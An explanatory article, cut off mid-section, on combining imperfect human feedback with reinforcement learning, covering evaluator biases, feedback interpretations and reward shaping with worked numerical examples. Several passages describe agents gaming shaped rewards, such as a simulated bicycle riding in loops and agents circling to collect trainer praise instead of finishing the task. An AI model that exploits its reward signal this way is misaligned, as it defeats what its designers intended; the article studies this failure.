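# Combining imperfect human feedback with reinforcement learning when people misjudge long-term consequences

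## Two sources of learning: the task reward and the human judge

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns a task by trial and error. It receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings in more reward. Often a person can also watch the agent and signal approval or disapproval. The reward defines success, but it may arrive late and rarely. The person can respond at once but has to guess what an action will lead to, and people often overestimate or underestimate distant consequences. Whether such guesses still help an agent that also learns from the reward depends on how its designers combine the two signals and what kinds of mistakes the person makes.

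### Learning from reward alone

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state (its current situation) and picks one of several actions. The environment then moves it to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the task reward, which comes from either the environment itself or an automatic checker. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

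Rewards usually lose weight with delay. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), sets how fast: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its face value. With γ at 0.9, a reward two steps ahead keeps 0.81 of its weight. With γ at 0 the agent cares about the next reward only, and with γ at 1 delay makes no difference. The discounted sum of the task rewards still to come is the return:

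return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For example, in a small invented task with γ = 0.9, an agent starts in state A and can choose from three actions. "Short" gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. "Long" gives no immediate reward and takes the agent through B and C. The agent receives 4 when it leaves C, so the return is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. "Lure" gives no immediate reward and leads to D, where the agent receives 1, for a return of 0.9. "Long" is the right choice because it has the highest return.

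Three further quantities recur in everything that follows. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe as the relative gain from an action over the average action in that state:

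A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the agent in the example picks among its three actions with equal probability, state A has a value of about 2.05. The advantages are then +1.19 for "long", −0.05 for "short" and −1.15 for "lure". An action's advantage depends on how the agent acts. "Short" has a Q-value of 2 in every case, but its advantage is +1.10 for an agent that always takes "lure" and −1.24 for one that has learned to take "long".

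The agent doesn't know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. One standard method is Q-learning, which Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, write as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each step the agent moves its old estimate some way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action it can see from the new state. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries one at random.

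### Delayed reward and the person who looks ahead

Chess shows why learning from the task reward can be difficult. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) models chess with a reward of 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a stalemate. A brilliant move and a blunder in the middle of the game therefore both get a reward of 0. The agent has to work out afterwards which moves were responsible for the result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

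This happens to a small degree even in the three-action task. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 1. A single try of "short" sets its estimate to 2, which is correct. A single try of "long" teaches the agent only that leaving C gives a reward of 4. The estimate for "long" at A stays at 0 because the estimate at B was still 0 when the agent passed through. A second trip raises B to 3.6, and only a third raises "long" to 3.24. Until then, "short" looks best, so the agent keeps taking it. If the agent acts at random one time in ten, it takes "long" in one episode out of thirty, so the two further trips take sixty episodes on average. Some methods pass a reward back along a path faster, but the agent must still make the trip first.

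A person who knows what lies beyond C could approve of "long" the first time the agent tries it. This is the idea behind TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argued that long-term credit assignment is no longer a problem when an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects and responds soon after it. The trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a key. When steps come too fast to rate one by one, the program spreads each signal over the last few. A supervised learner then fits a function H(s, a), called the human model, that predicts how the trainer would judge action a in state s. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The program skips the update when the trainer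 is silent, since silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention.

A TAMER agent doesn't add up the approval it expects in future, so it behaves as if its discount factor, γ, were 0. It can do this even in a task where the future matters because the trainer has already looked ahead when judging each action. Approval is therefore more like a noisy Q-value than a reward. In a later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone point out that rewards and Q-values coincide at a discount factor of 0, so a model of the human signal is then also a model of action values. They also noticed that five of six earlier projects with human trainers had used discount factors from 0.7 to 0.9, whereas factors below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards. The sixth used 0.99 but made 200 decisions a second, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13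 per cent of its weight.

Suppose that in the three-action task, a trainer with perfect foresight rates each step by its true Q-value, and the agent sums these ratings as though they were rewards. The total for "Long" is then 3.24 + 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.81 × 4 = 9.72, which is too high because the agent has counted the single reward of 4 three times. Summing the ratings this way raises a path's total merely because it has more steps.

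TAMER agents learned quickly and were well ahead of ordinary reinforcement learners in the early sessions of Tetris and Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. With more episodes, many of the ordinary learners overtook them, and some TAMER agents stopped improving at a lower level of performance. Knox and Stone attribute this to differences between the two signals. The task reward carries little information but is "flawless by definition", while human feedback is rich in information but has flaws such as mistakes, low standards and boredom.

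For distant consequences, the flaw that matters in a teacher is a wrong forecast. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), a paper on teaching robots to handle objects, attributes the long-term information in evaluative feedback to the teacher's prior knowledge of the domain. Where that knowledge runs out, the feedback reflects whatever the teacher believes will happen, whether or not it is right. Forecasting well is separate from being skilled at the task. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment with a later version of TAMER in which the agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Those trainers could recognise a good action even though they couldn't reliably produce one, but a trainer who misjudges where an action leads can't recognise whether it is good.

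### Four readings of the same signal

A person who presses "+1" has not said what the number measures. The designer has to decide, and designers have decided in four different ways. (All four concern evaluative feedback. Najar and Chetouani distinguish it from corrective feedback, in which the person also indicates what the agent should have done.)

The simplest choice is to treat the human's feedback as a reward. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, define this case as f(s, a) = R(s, a), meaning the trainer reports only the immediate reward for the current step. At state A, "long" would get 0 and "short" would get 2. The trainer doesn't need to predict long-term consequences, so misjudging them does no harm, but the agent still has to learn those consequences itself. Shah and colleagues also note behavioural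 evidence that people don't typically give this kind of feedback.

TAMER fits the second interpretation, which treats feedback as value. Under this interpretation, the trainer has a desired policy in mind, and the feedback roughly matches the action's Q-value under that policy. The same action in the same state should therefore always get the same rating, regardless of the agent's recent behavior.

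*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people don't rate that way. Online participants were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones. Some first watched the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and some saw it walk the ideal route. Then every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the first step of that detour +9.8 on average if they had seen the dog walk through the green squares, −18.3 if they had already seen the detour, and −10.8 if they had seen the ideal route. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is closer to an advantage, a measure of whether the agent is improving on its usual behaviour, and built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) based on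 this conclusion.

The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on the agent's past behaviour, but it fits the advantage formula only loosely. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet the trainers who had already seen it take the detour gave the lowest average rating, and the difference between them and the group that had seen the ideal route was not statistically significant. The advantage reading still matters for detecting bad foresight, because a trainer who approves of "short" may be far-sighted if the agent has so far been taking the lure.

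The last reading treats feedback as a label: this was the right action, or it wasn't. Shah and colleagues write it as 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise. A method called Advise, which Zhang and colleagues describe, allows for wrong labels. It takes the trainer to be correct with probability C and computes the probability that an action is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

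where Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C at 0.8 and three more "right" labels than "wrong", the result is 98 per cent.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested several algorithms on simulated feedback, and according to Zhang and colleagues, convergence depended critically on the feedback being of the kind the designers had assumed. Shah and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a variant of COACH that they prove converges under reward, label and advantage feedback. With labels, however, it converges to the policy the trainer has in mind, even if that policy is bad.

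### Two mistaken evaluators

Two imaginary people will judge the agent in the three-action task. Evaluator 1 is impatient and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.5 per step. To her, "long" is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, less than the 2 that "short" gives immediately, so she approves of "short" (+1) and disapproves of "long" (−1). Evaluator 2 uses the task's own discount factor of 0.9, and his only mistake is thinking that state D is worth 5. He values "lure" at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and would have the agent choose it.

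| Action at A | True return | Evaluator 1's estimate | Evaluator 2's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | 3.24 | 1 | 3.24 |
| Lure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that follows Evaluator 1 exactly earns 2 per episode, slightly less than the 2.05 it would average by choosing at random. Following Evaluator 2 earns it 0.9.

How far a person misjudges the future matters less than whether the error changes the ranking of the actions. Knox and Stone observe that an agent which takes the action with the highest predicted approval needs the human model only to rank the actions correctly. Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 values "long" at 2.56, which is too low but still above 2. The order flips only when the discount factor falls below about 0.71. Evaluator 2 could likewise believe that D was worth 3.5, more than three times its true value, and still recommend "long".

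Whether the error repeats matters even more. Random errors, such as a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention, are called noise, and they average out over many judgements. If a trainer labels an action correctly four times out of five, and the slips are independent, the majority of five labels is wrong about 6 per cent of the time and the majority of twenty-five about 0.04 per cent. Bias is error that repeats in the same direction. Evaluator 1 will disapprove of "long" on the hundredth viewing for the same reason as on the first, so more feedback from her only makes the human model reproduce her mistake more accurately.

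The parameter C in Advise accounts for noise but not bias. Suppose Evaluator 1 labels "short" as right five times in a row. With C at 0.8, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent probability that "short" is the right action. The agent becomes almost certain of the wrong answer because Evaluator 1 is consistent, which would be a virtue in a far-sighted judge.

### What counts as an improvement

Human feedback can "improve" an agent in several senses. Knox and Stone called a combination of the two signals successful if it raised either the total task reward over all of training or the final performance, compared with reinforcement learning alone or with the human model alone. The total mostly reflects how fast the agent learns, and an agent that learns fast can still perform poorly at the end of training.

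The two comparisons also set very different standards. An agent beats Evaluator 1's advice with any return above 2, which is a low standard. In the three-action task, no agent can beat the final policy of reinforcement learning alone, because reinforcement learning ends up taking "long" anyway, and feedback can only help it learn to do so sooner. Feedback can improve the final policy only where the ordinary learner would have stalled, for example because it never finds the distant reward or runs out of time.

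Bad advice can hurt the agent much more than good advice can help it here. Over 500 episodes, the agent loses about 74 units of return by spending sixty on "short" instead of "long", so a perfect adviser could improve its return by roughly that much at most. If an adviser keeps it on "short" for all 500, it loses 620. This explains why *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) requires that, long after the person has stopped giving feedback, the set of best policies be the one the task reward defines.

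That condition makes sense only if the task reward is right, a strong assumption that most methods for combining the two signals make. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that adjust the learning signal during training, notes that in many practical tasks the available reward is only an imperfect proxy for what the designers want. Suppose the reward of 4 after C were a programming error and the correct figure were 2. "Long" would then be worth 1.62, Evaluator 1 would have been right to prefer "short", and an agent that had learned to overrule her would be making a mistake.

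## How people misjudge what an action will lead to

Evaluator 1 gives the distant future too little weight, and Evaluator 2 misunderstands the environment. Both evaluators are invented, but real people make the same mistakes in experiments. People also mispredict what the agent will do after the action they are judging. Some have habits, such as praising more than they criticise, that distort their feedback even when their forecast is right. Most of these causes can make a judgement too high or too low.

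### A wrong picture of the environment

Someone who thinks a safe shortcut is dangerous will steer the agent away from it, and a program that treats this feedback as a pure expression of preference may infer that the person likes long routes. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether feedback depends on such beliefs. Their 211 participants were mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, and about 70 per cent had little or no familiarity with AI.

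Participants planned walks for Elfie, a cartoon elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each map was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with between 12 and 25 holes. The researchers worked out the best route on each map for both stable and slippery ground, using a reward of 10 for the cookie, −1 for each step and −100 for a hole. Elfie always goes where she means to on stable ground, but on slippery ground she has a one-in-three chance of sliding towards the hole whenever she stands beside one. Each slippery tile beside a hole therefore lowers her expected reward by about 33, as much as 33 extra steps would, so even a long detour around it is worth taking.

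The goal was the same for everyone. Participants were randomly assigned maps, half of dry grass and half of ice and snow, and separately assigned one of two texts at random. One text described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, while the other described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the drop. Participants then saw a plan that ran along the edge and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely Elfie was to slip.

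Participants then gave feedback in three games. In one, they chose the better of two routes. In another, they corrected a planned route by dragging points on it. In the third, they placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan again. Each game's score measured whether a participant's routes were closer to the best route for slippery ground or the best route for stable ground.

The text changed the feedback in both settings. To find out how much of the change was due to beliefs about slipping, Shaheen and colleagues multiplied the text's estimated effect on the slip rating by the estimated change in feedback associated with each unit change in that rating. The product is called the indirect effect.

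| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on the slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback per unit of slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining direct effect of the text | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Shaheen and colleagues don't say how they coded the two texts, but the signs of the effects make sense if the numbers show the effect of reading the safe text instead of the dangerous one. People who read that the ground was safe thought a slip less likely, and this change in belief shifted their feedback towards the short route along the edge by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on grass and 0.3 on ice. The difference between the two settings could be due to chance.

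With the direct effect included, the text's total effect is about one standard deviation in each setting. The slip rating accounts for a little over half of that effect in the grass setting and a third in the ice setting. The rating was a single question on a five-point scale, so it may have missed part of what people believed. Some participants may also have treated the text as an instruction, although the researchers had worded both texts as descriptions of the ground. The indirect effects have a further weakness that the total effect doesn't. The researchers assigned the texts at random, but participants chose their own slip ratings, so the link from belief to feedback depends on statistical controls for what participants believed and did beforehand.

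The pattern was similar in all three games, with no significant differences between them. Replacing comparisons with corrections, or corrections with an off switch, is therefore unlikely to remove the error. People underestimate the route along the edge when they wrongly believe it is dangerous and overestimate it when they wrongly believe it is safe.

The trial used a simple grid and two texts that directly contradicted each other, whereas most real misconceptions are subtler. Elfie also never carried out a plan, so no one could learn from seeing whether she slipped. Watching an agent act might correct some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may stop the agent from trying the action that would prove them wrong. An agent that also learns from the task reward can avoid this problem if it sometimes tries the edge despite the person's feedback.

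### Planning that stops too soon

People can know exactly how an environment works and still not think far enough ahead. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* with a game of six boxes. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move had a fixed gain or loss. Once participants knew the layout, they received a starting box and two to eight moves, and tried to earn as much as they could. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, far too many to check one by one.

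Some moves brought a large loss but could be followed by a gain of 140. The loss was 140 for one group of participants, 100 for another and 70 for a third. At 140, participants could avoid the loss without earning less, because there was always an equally good sequence without it. At 100 and 70, avoiding it often meant earning less. Participants in all three groups still tended to stop thinking about a sequence once they came to the large loss, a habit that Huys and colleagues call pruning. People could overcome this habit in short plans. When the loss was worth taking, they took it in a plan of three moves, but they tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a plan of five.

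The researchers fitted several models to these choices. A model that assumed people follow every sequence to its end predicted 77 per cent of the choices. The best model predicted 91 per cent. It assumed that people stop following a sequence with one probability after a large loss and another after any other move, and that they learn to like boxes that have usually paid well.

Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) note in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* that a fixed chance of stopping at each step when planning ahead has the same effect as a discount factor. Evaluator 1's factor of 0.5 could therefore describe someone who stops half the time at each step. She would reach the reward of 4 one time in four, so on average she would value "long" at 1.

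Pruning is harder to describe with a discount factor because the chance that a person stops looking ahead depends on the rewards and losses along the way. Suppose the first step of "long" had a reward of −1. The return from "long" would fall to 2.24, which is still better than the 2 from "short". Someone who stops at the loss would value "long" at −1, even if they would have valued it correctly without the loss, and no single discount factor fits both judgements.

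Pruning leads people to underestimate plans that begin badly, but a learned liking for certain boxes can lead them to overestimate such plans. From one box, participants could lose 20 by moving to another box from which they could usually reach the large gain. When they had only one move left, they could not reach that gain, and the other button would have paid them 20. They still chose the losing move about 40 per cent of the time. A short horizon also leads people to overestimate actions that bring immediate gains and later losses.

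The pruning result has held up in a second sample. Faulkner and colleagues gave 48 rounds of the game to 30 people with depression and 31 without, treating the first half as practice. Both groups ignored branches that began with a large loss, regardless of what came after it. The best-fitting model accounted for people weighing losses more heavily than gains, so a strong dislike of losses can't explain the whole effect. Huys and colleagues had found a link between pruning and mild depressive symptoms, but Faulkner and colleagues found no difference between the groups.

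Choices alone don't show which outcomes a person considered. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues tracked this by hiding the payoffs on a three-step route map and charging participants $1 to uncover each one. The payoffs went up to 4 at the first step, 8 at the second and 48 at the third, so a route's total depended mostly on the last step. On the first problem, 38 per cent of participants in an untrained group uncovered only first-step payoffs, and another 34 per cent chose a route without planning. After 30 problems, these shares had fallen to 9 and 26 per cent.

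The improvement suggests that some short-sightedness comes from inexperience, which people can overcome when they quickly see the results of their choices. A trainer who approves an action but never learns how it turned out can't improve this way. However, all of these participants were planning their own moves rather than judging an agent's, so the percentages may differ for evaluators.

### Guessing what the agent will do next

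An action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. In the three-action task, "long" leads to a reward only if the agent continues through B and C. If the agent went wrong at B four times in ten and got nothing each of those times, "long" would be worth 1.94, so "short" would be better. Someone who understands the environment and looks far enough ahead can still give bad advice if they assume the agent is more capable than it is.

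Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people typically compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They propose that people prefer the clip whose actions have the higher advantage under the policy they imagine the agent will follow:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(αA₁) / [exp(αA₁) + exp(αA₂)]

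A₁ and A₂ are the discounted sums of the advantages in each clip, and α sets how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher sum. An earlier model used the same formula but assumed that people imagine an agent that acts perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A person who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and a car that learns from this preference but drives less than perfectly may go over the edge.

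They also prove a limit on the damage. If a person's estimate of one Q-value is off by δ from the belief that would produce the best trained policy, the expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

This limit is ten times the error when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. The proof assumes noise-free preferences and an agent that stores a separate choice for every state and obeys every preference. The limit is a worst case, since an error too small to change which action ranks highest does no harm.

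To see what happens within that limit, Dandekar and colleagues used simulated evaluators to train agents in a 7-by-7 grid with two cliff cells. The agents moved at random some fraction of the time, and the evaluators' assumption about that fraction could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Random moves the evaluator assumed | Agent: none | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
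|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief about the agent gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10 per cent random moves, which did better when evaluators thought it was perfect. Underrating a good agent did more harm in this grid than overrating a clumsy one, the danger that the cliff road illustrates. When evaluators assumed that a perfect agent made 30 per cent random moves, its return fell from 7.92 to 1.71. Assuming that the clumsiest agent was perfect lowered its return by only about 1.1.

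Simulated evaluators hold whatever beliefs researchers give them, so Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs about an agent affect their choices. They recruited 259 participants for a study with a simulated self-driving car. Before giving feedback, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. All of the driving was legal. Each group had 46 people after the researchers removed inattentive participants and made the groups equal in size.

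Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than participants who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the probability that the crash viewer is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person is. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

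The crash video may have made people more nervous about driving in general. To check whether it had changed their view of this car, the researchers asked them what the car still needed to learn and had the language model GPT-4 score the answers. The scores were lower after the crash video, which supports the researchers' explanation without ruling out general nervousness. If the researchers are right, people who overrate an agent also overestimate actions that need skill later on, and people who underrate it underestimate those actions.

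### Habits of giving feedback

A trainer can correctly predict what an action will lead to and still give a misleading reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) had 18 people try to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could use the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could attach it to a particular object. All but one taught her the task.

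On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most participants were already giving more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so her progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that some people stopped giving negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

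Too much praise makes actions look better than they are. If every action in a state got the same extra praise, their ranking wouldn't change. But an agent that adds up rewards over time can learn to go round in circles collecting praise (discussed in the next section).

People also used the reward to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf, a state that isn't part of any correct way to make the cake. They seem to have meant that she should pick it up. But the algorithm applied the reward to the state Sophie was in and the action that had brought her there, so it overestimated the value of that action even when people were right about what she should do next.

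People gave more feedback as training went on, through the first three quarters, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less as the novelty wore off. By the third quarter, many were sending about one reward per action. Some participants explained that they had come to see that their feedback was helping. Q-learning, however, benefits more from early rewards.

Newer measurements show how much one person's judgements vary. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers rate 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. The workers didn't know that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. Half of them rated each clip as good or bad, and on average they gave the same answer both times for 76.3 per cent of the clips. The others used a scale from 0 to 10. They repeated their exact rating only 25.2 per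 cent of the time, but 77.7 per cent of their second ratings were within two points of the first.

If the changes in the good-or-bad ratings were independent random errors, 76.3 per cent agreement would mean that a person gives their usual answer about 86 per cent of the time. Averaging would remove this noise but not any bias in the usual answer.

Not all of the changes were random, however. Between the first hundred clips and the second, the average rating moved by more than about 10 per cent for 74 of the 90 workers, and in 48 cases it went up. Those 48 workers tended to rate the same behaviour higher later in the session, even though the robot hadn't improved. The average worker's ratings on the 0-to-10 scale also differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the other workers.

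These differences don't always ruin learning. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots using as many grades as they liked. They used between 4 and 12, and often gave different grades to clips with similar returns. Agents that learned from these ratings still did only slightly worse than agents that learned from simulated ratings. The robots' tasks were reaching for a target and hopping, where a rater can see most of the consequences within the clip, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with distant consequences.

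### Simulated evaluators and real people

Eight participants is a small sample, but many algorithms in this field have been tested with no outside participants. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of learning from human preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors, and only 41 per cent of those had included non-experts. So at most about nine of the 45 studies tested whether an algorithm works with feedback from non-experts.

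The usual substitute for a person is a program that computes its feedback from the true reward. The program is cheap to run and its results are repeatable, but its feedback doesn't reflect people's false beliefs about the environment or the agent, or their tendency to stop thinking ahead when they come to a loss. Researchers can add errors to the feedback, but Lindner and El-Assady (2022) observed in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most human models in reinforcement learning included noise while assuming that people were unbiased. Such models omit systematic errors, which more feedback can't remove.

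Lindner and El-Assady welcomed one exception, a benchmark called B-Pref, whose simulated evaluators can make systematic mistakes or give "myopic" feedback, but they noted that these errors weren't based on human data. B-Pref's myopic evaluators give more weight to what they saw most recently in a clip, so they have a short memory rather than trouble foreseeing what happens after the clip ends. An algorithm can therefore do well with them without being tested on someone like Evaluator 1.

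## Adding human feedback to the reward

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to add them together. At each step, the program multiplies the human model's prediction by a weight β (beta) and adds the result to the task reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a)

Any ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise R′ instead of R. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds an extra term to the task reward to speed up learning.

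Suppose Evaluator 1 gives "short" +1 and "long" −1, and gives no feedback at later steps. The return from "short" becomes 2 + β and the return from "long" becomes 3.24 − β, so "short" has the higher return when β is above 0.62. An agent that then settles on "short" is learning correctly, because "short" is the best action under R′. Neither more training nor more feedback from Evaluator 1 can fix the agent's preference for "short".

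Random mistakes do less harm. If a far-sighted trainer presses the wrong key one time in five, H settles near +0.6 for "long" and −0.6 for "short", and "long" still has the higher sum at any weight. If Evaluator 2 approves of "lure" and disapproves of the other two actions, "lure" becomes the best action once β is above 1.17. His advice is worse than Evaluator 1's, but it does permanent harm only at a larger weight because the true returns are further apart.

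A designer might therefore keep β small, but the safe limit depends on the gap between the returns, which the agent hasn't learned yet. A small weight also makes good advice less effective. Suppose a far-sighted trainer gives "long" +1 and "short" −1, and the agent has tried each once. Its estimates are β for "long", since the reward of 4 hasn't yet propagated back to A, and 2 − β for "short". The feedback makes the agent prefer "long" immediately only if β is above 1, and at that weight Evaluator 1's feedback would ruin the final policy.

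### When approval rewards going in circles

Adding feedback directly to the reward can go wrong even when the trainer ranks every action correctly. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, describes a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1998 case in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for progress. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward repeatedly.

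Human approval carries the same risk because people praise more than they criticise. Suppose state B in the three-action task had an extra action, "wait", that left the agent in B, and a trainer gave +0.5 for every step no matter what the agent did. With β at 1 and γ at 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Continuing through C is worth 4.55, made up of 3.6 in task reward and 0.95 in approval. An agent that maximises this total would therefore wait, even though the trainer has no preference for waiting, because finishing the task ends the approval.

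Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car and found that 45 had given more praise than criticism overall, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested what happens when an agent adds up this approval. They took models of 19 human trainers in Mountain Car and had new agents learn from each model for 4,000 episodes, with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. Over the last 500 episodes, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. Yet for every model, the agent with γ at 1 collected more predicted approval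 per episode than the agent with γ at 0. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models with γ at 1, and all five were going round in circles.

Those 19 people had trained agents that maximized only immediate approval, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that also took future approval into account. A second experiment therefore had online participants train a simulated robot that used one of five discount factors (γ) from the start. The robot had to reach a goal in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps, and a session ended once it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Robots with γ at 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than robots with γ at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Each group had only seven to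 ten people.

In 35 of the 42 human models from this experiment, the robot could repeat at least one loop for a positive total of approval. Most trainers whose robots had γ at 0.99 or 1 adapted by criticising more than they praised. But half of the trainers who mostly criticised had still created such a loop.

Neither experiment included a task reward, so they don't show how often loops would persist if human feedback were simply added to one. A task reward with a penalty for every step would remove a loop if the penalty was larger than β times the average approval. A single reward at the end, like the 4 after C, is less reliable at preventing loops, since a long enough loop can be worth more.

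One remedy is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment but sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal and kept counting its rewards, so finishing no longer cut off the approval. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged, so general praise does no harm. Robots now did about equally well with every discount factor below 1.

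The far-sighted robots were also better at finding a new route to the goal. When Knox and Stone blocked the best path just before the goal, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots with γ at 0.99 found another. Only one of 14 did so with γ at 0.9, and none did with lower values. A robot that has learned where the goal is, and not only a route to it, depends less on its trainer's judgement of each step, which could help when that judgement is short-sighted.

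However, this success relied on an algorithm that updated all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tested a version that mostly updated states near the robot, as practical algorithms do. Robots using this version took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the original algorithm. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar states look better than unexplored ones, so the robots kept going back to them. For practical uses, they recommend training agents to maximize only immediate approval.

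An agent that maximises R′ can't follow this recommendation, because it uses one discount factor for both signals. Setting γ near 0 would stop the loops, but it would also make the agent ignore the distant task reward and be even more short-sighted than Evaluator 1.

### Feedback with a deliberate bias

Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, measured how much damage biased feedback can do when added directly to the reward. A set of rules, rather than human participants, scored each step as a car drove along a simulated four-lane highway with 50 vehicles. The task reward favoured speed and the right-hand lane, and penalised collisions. Each episode lasted up to 40 steps.

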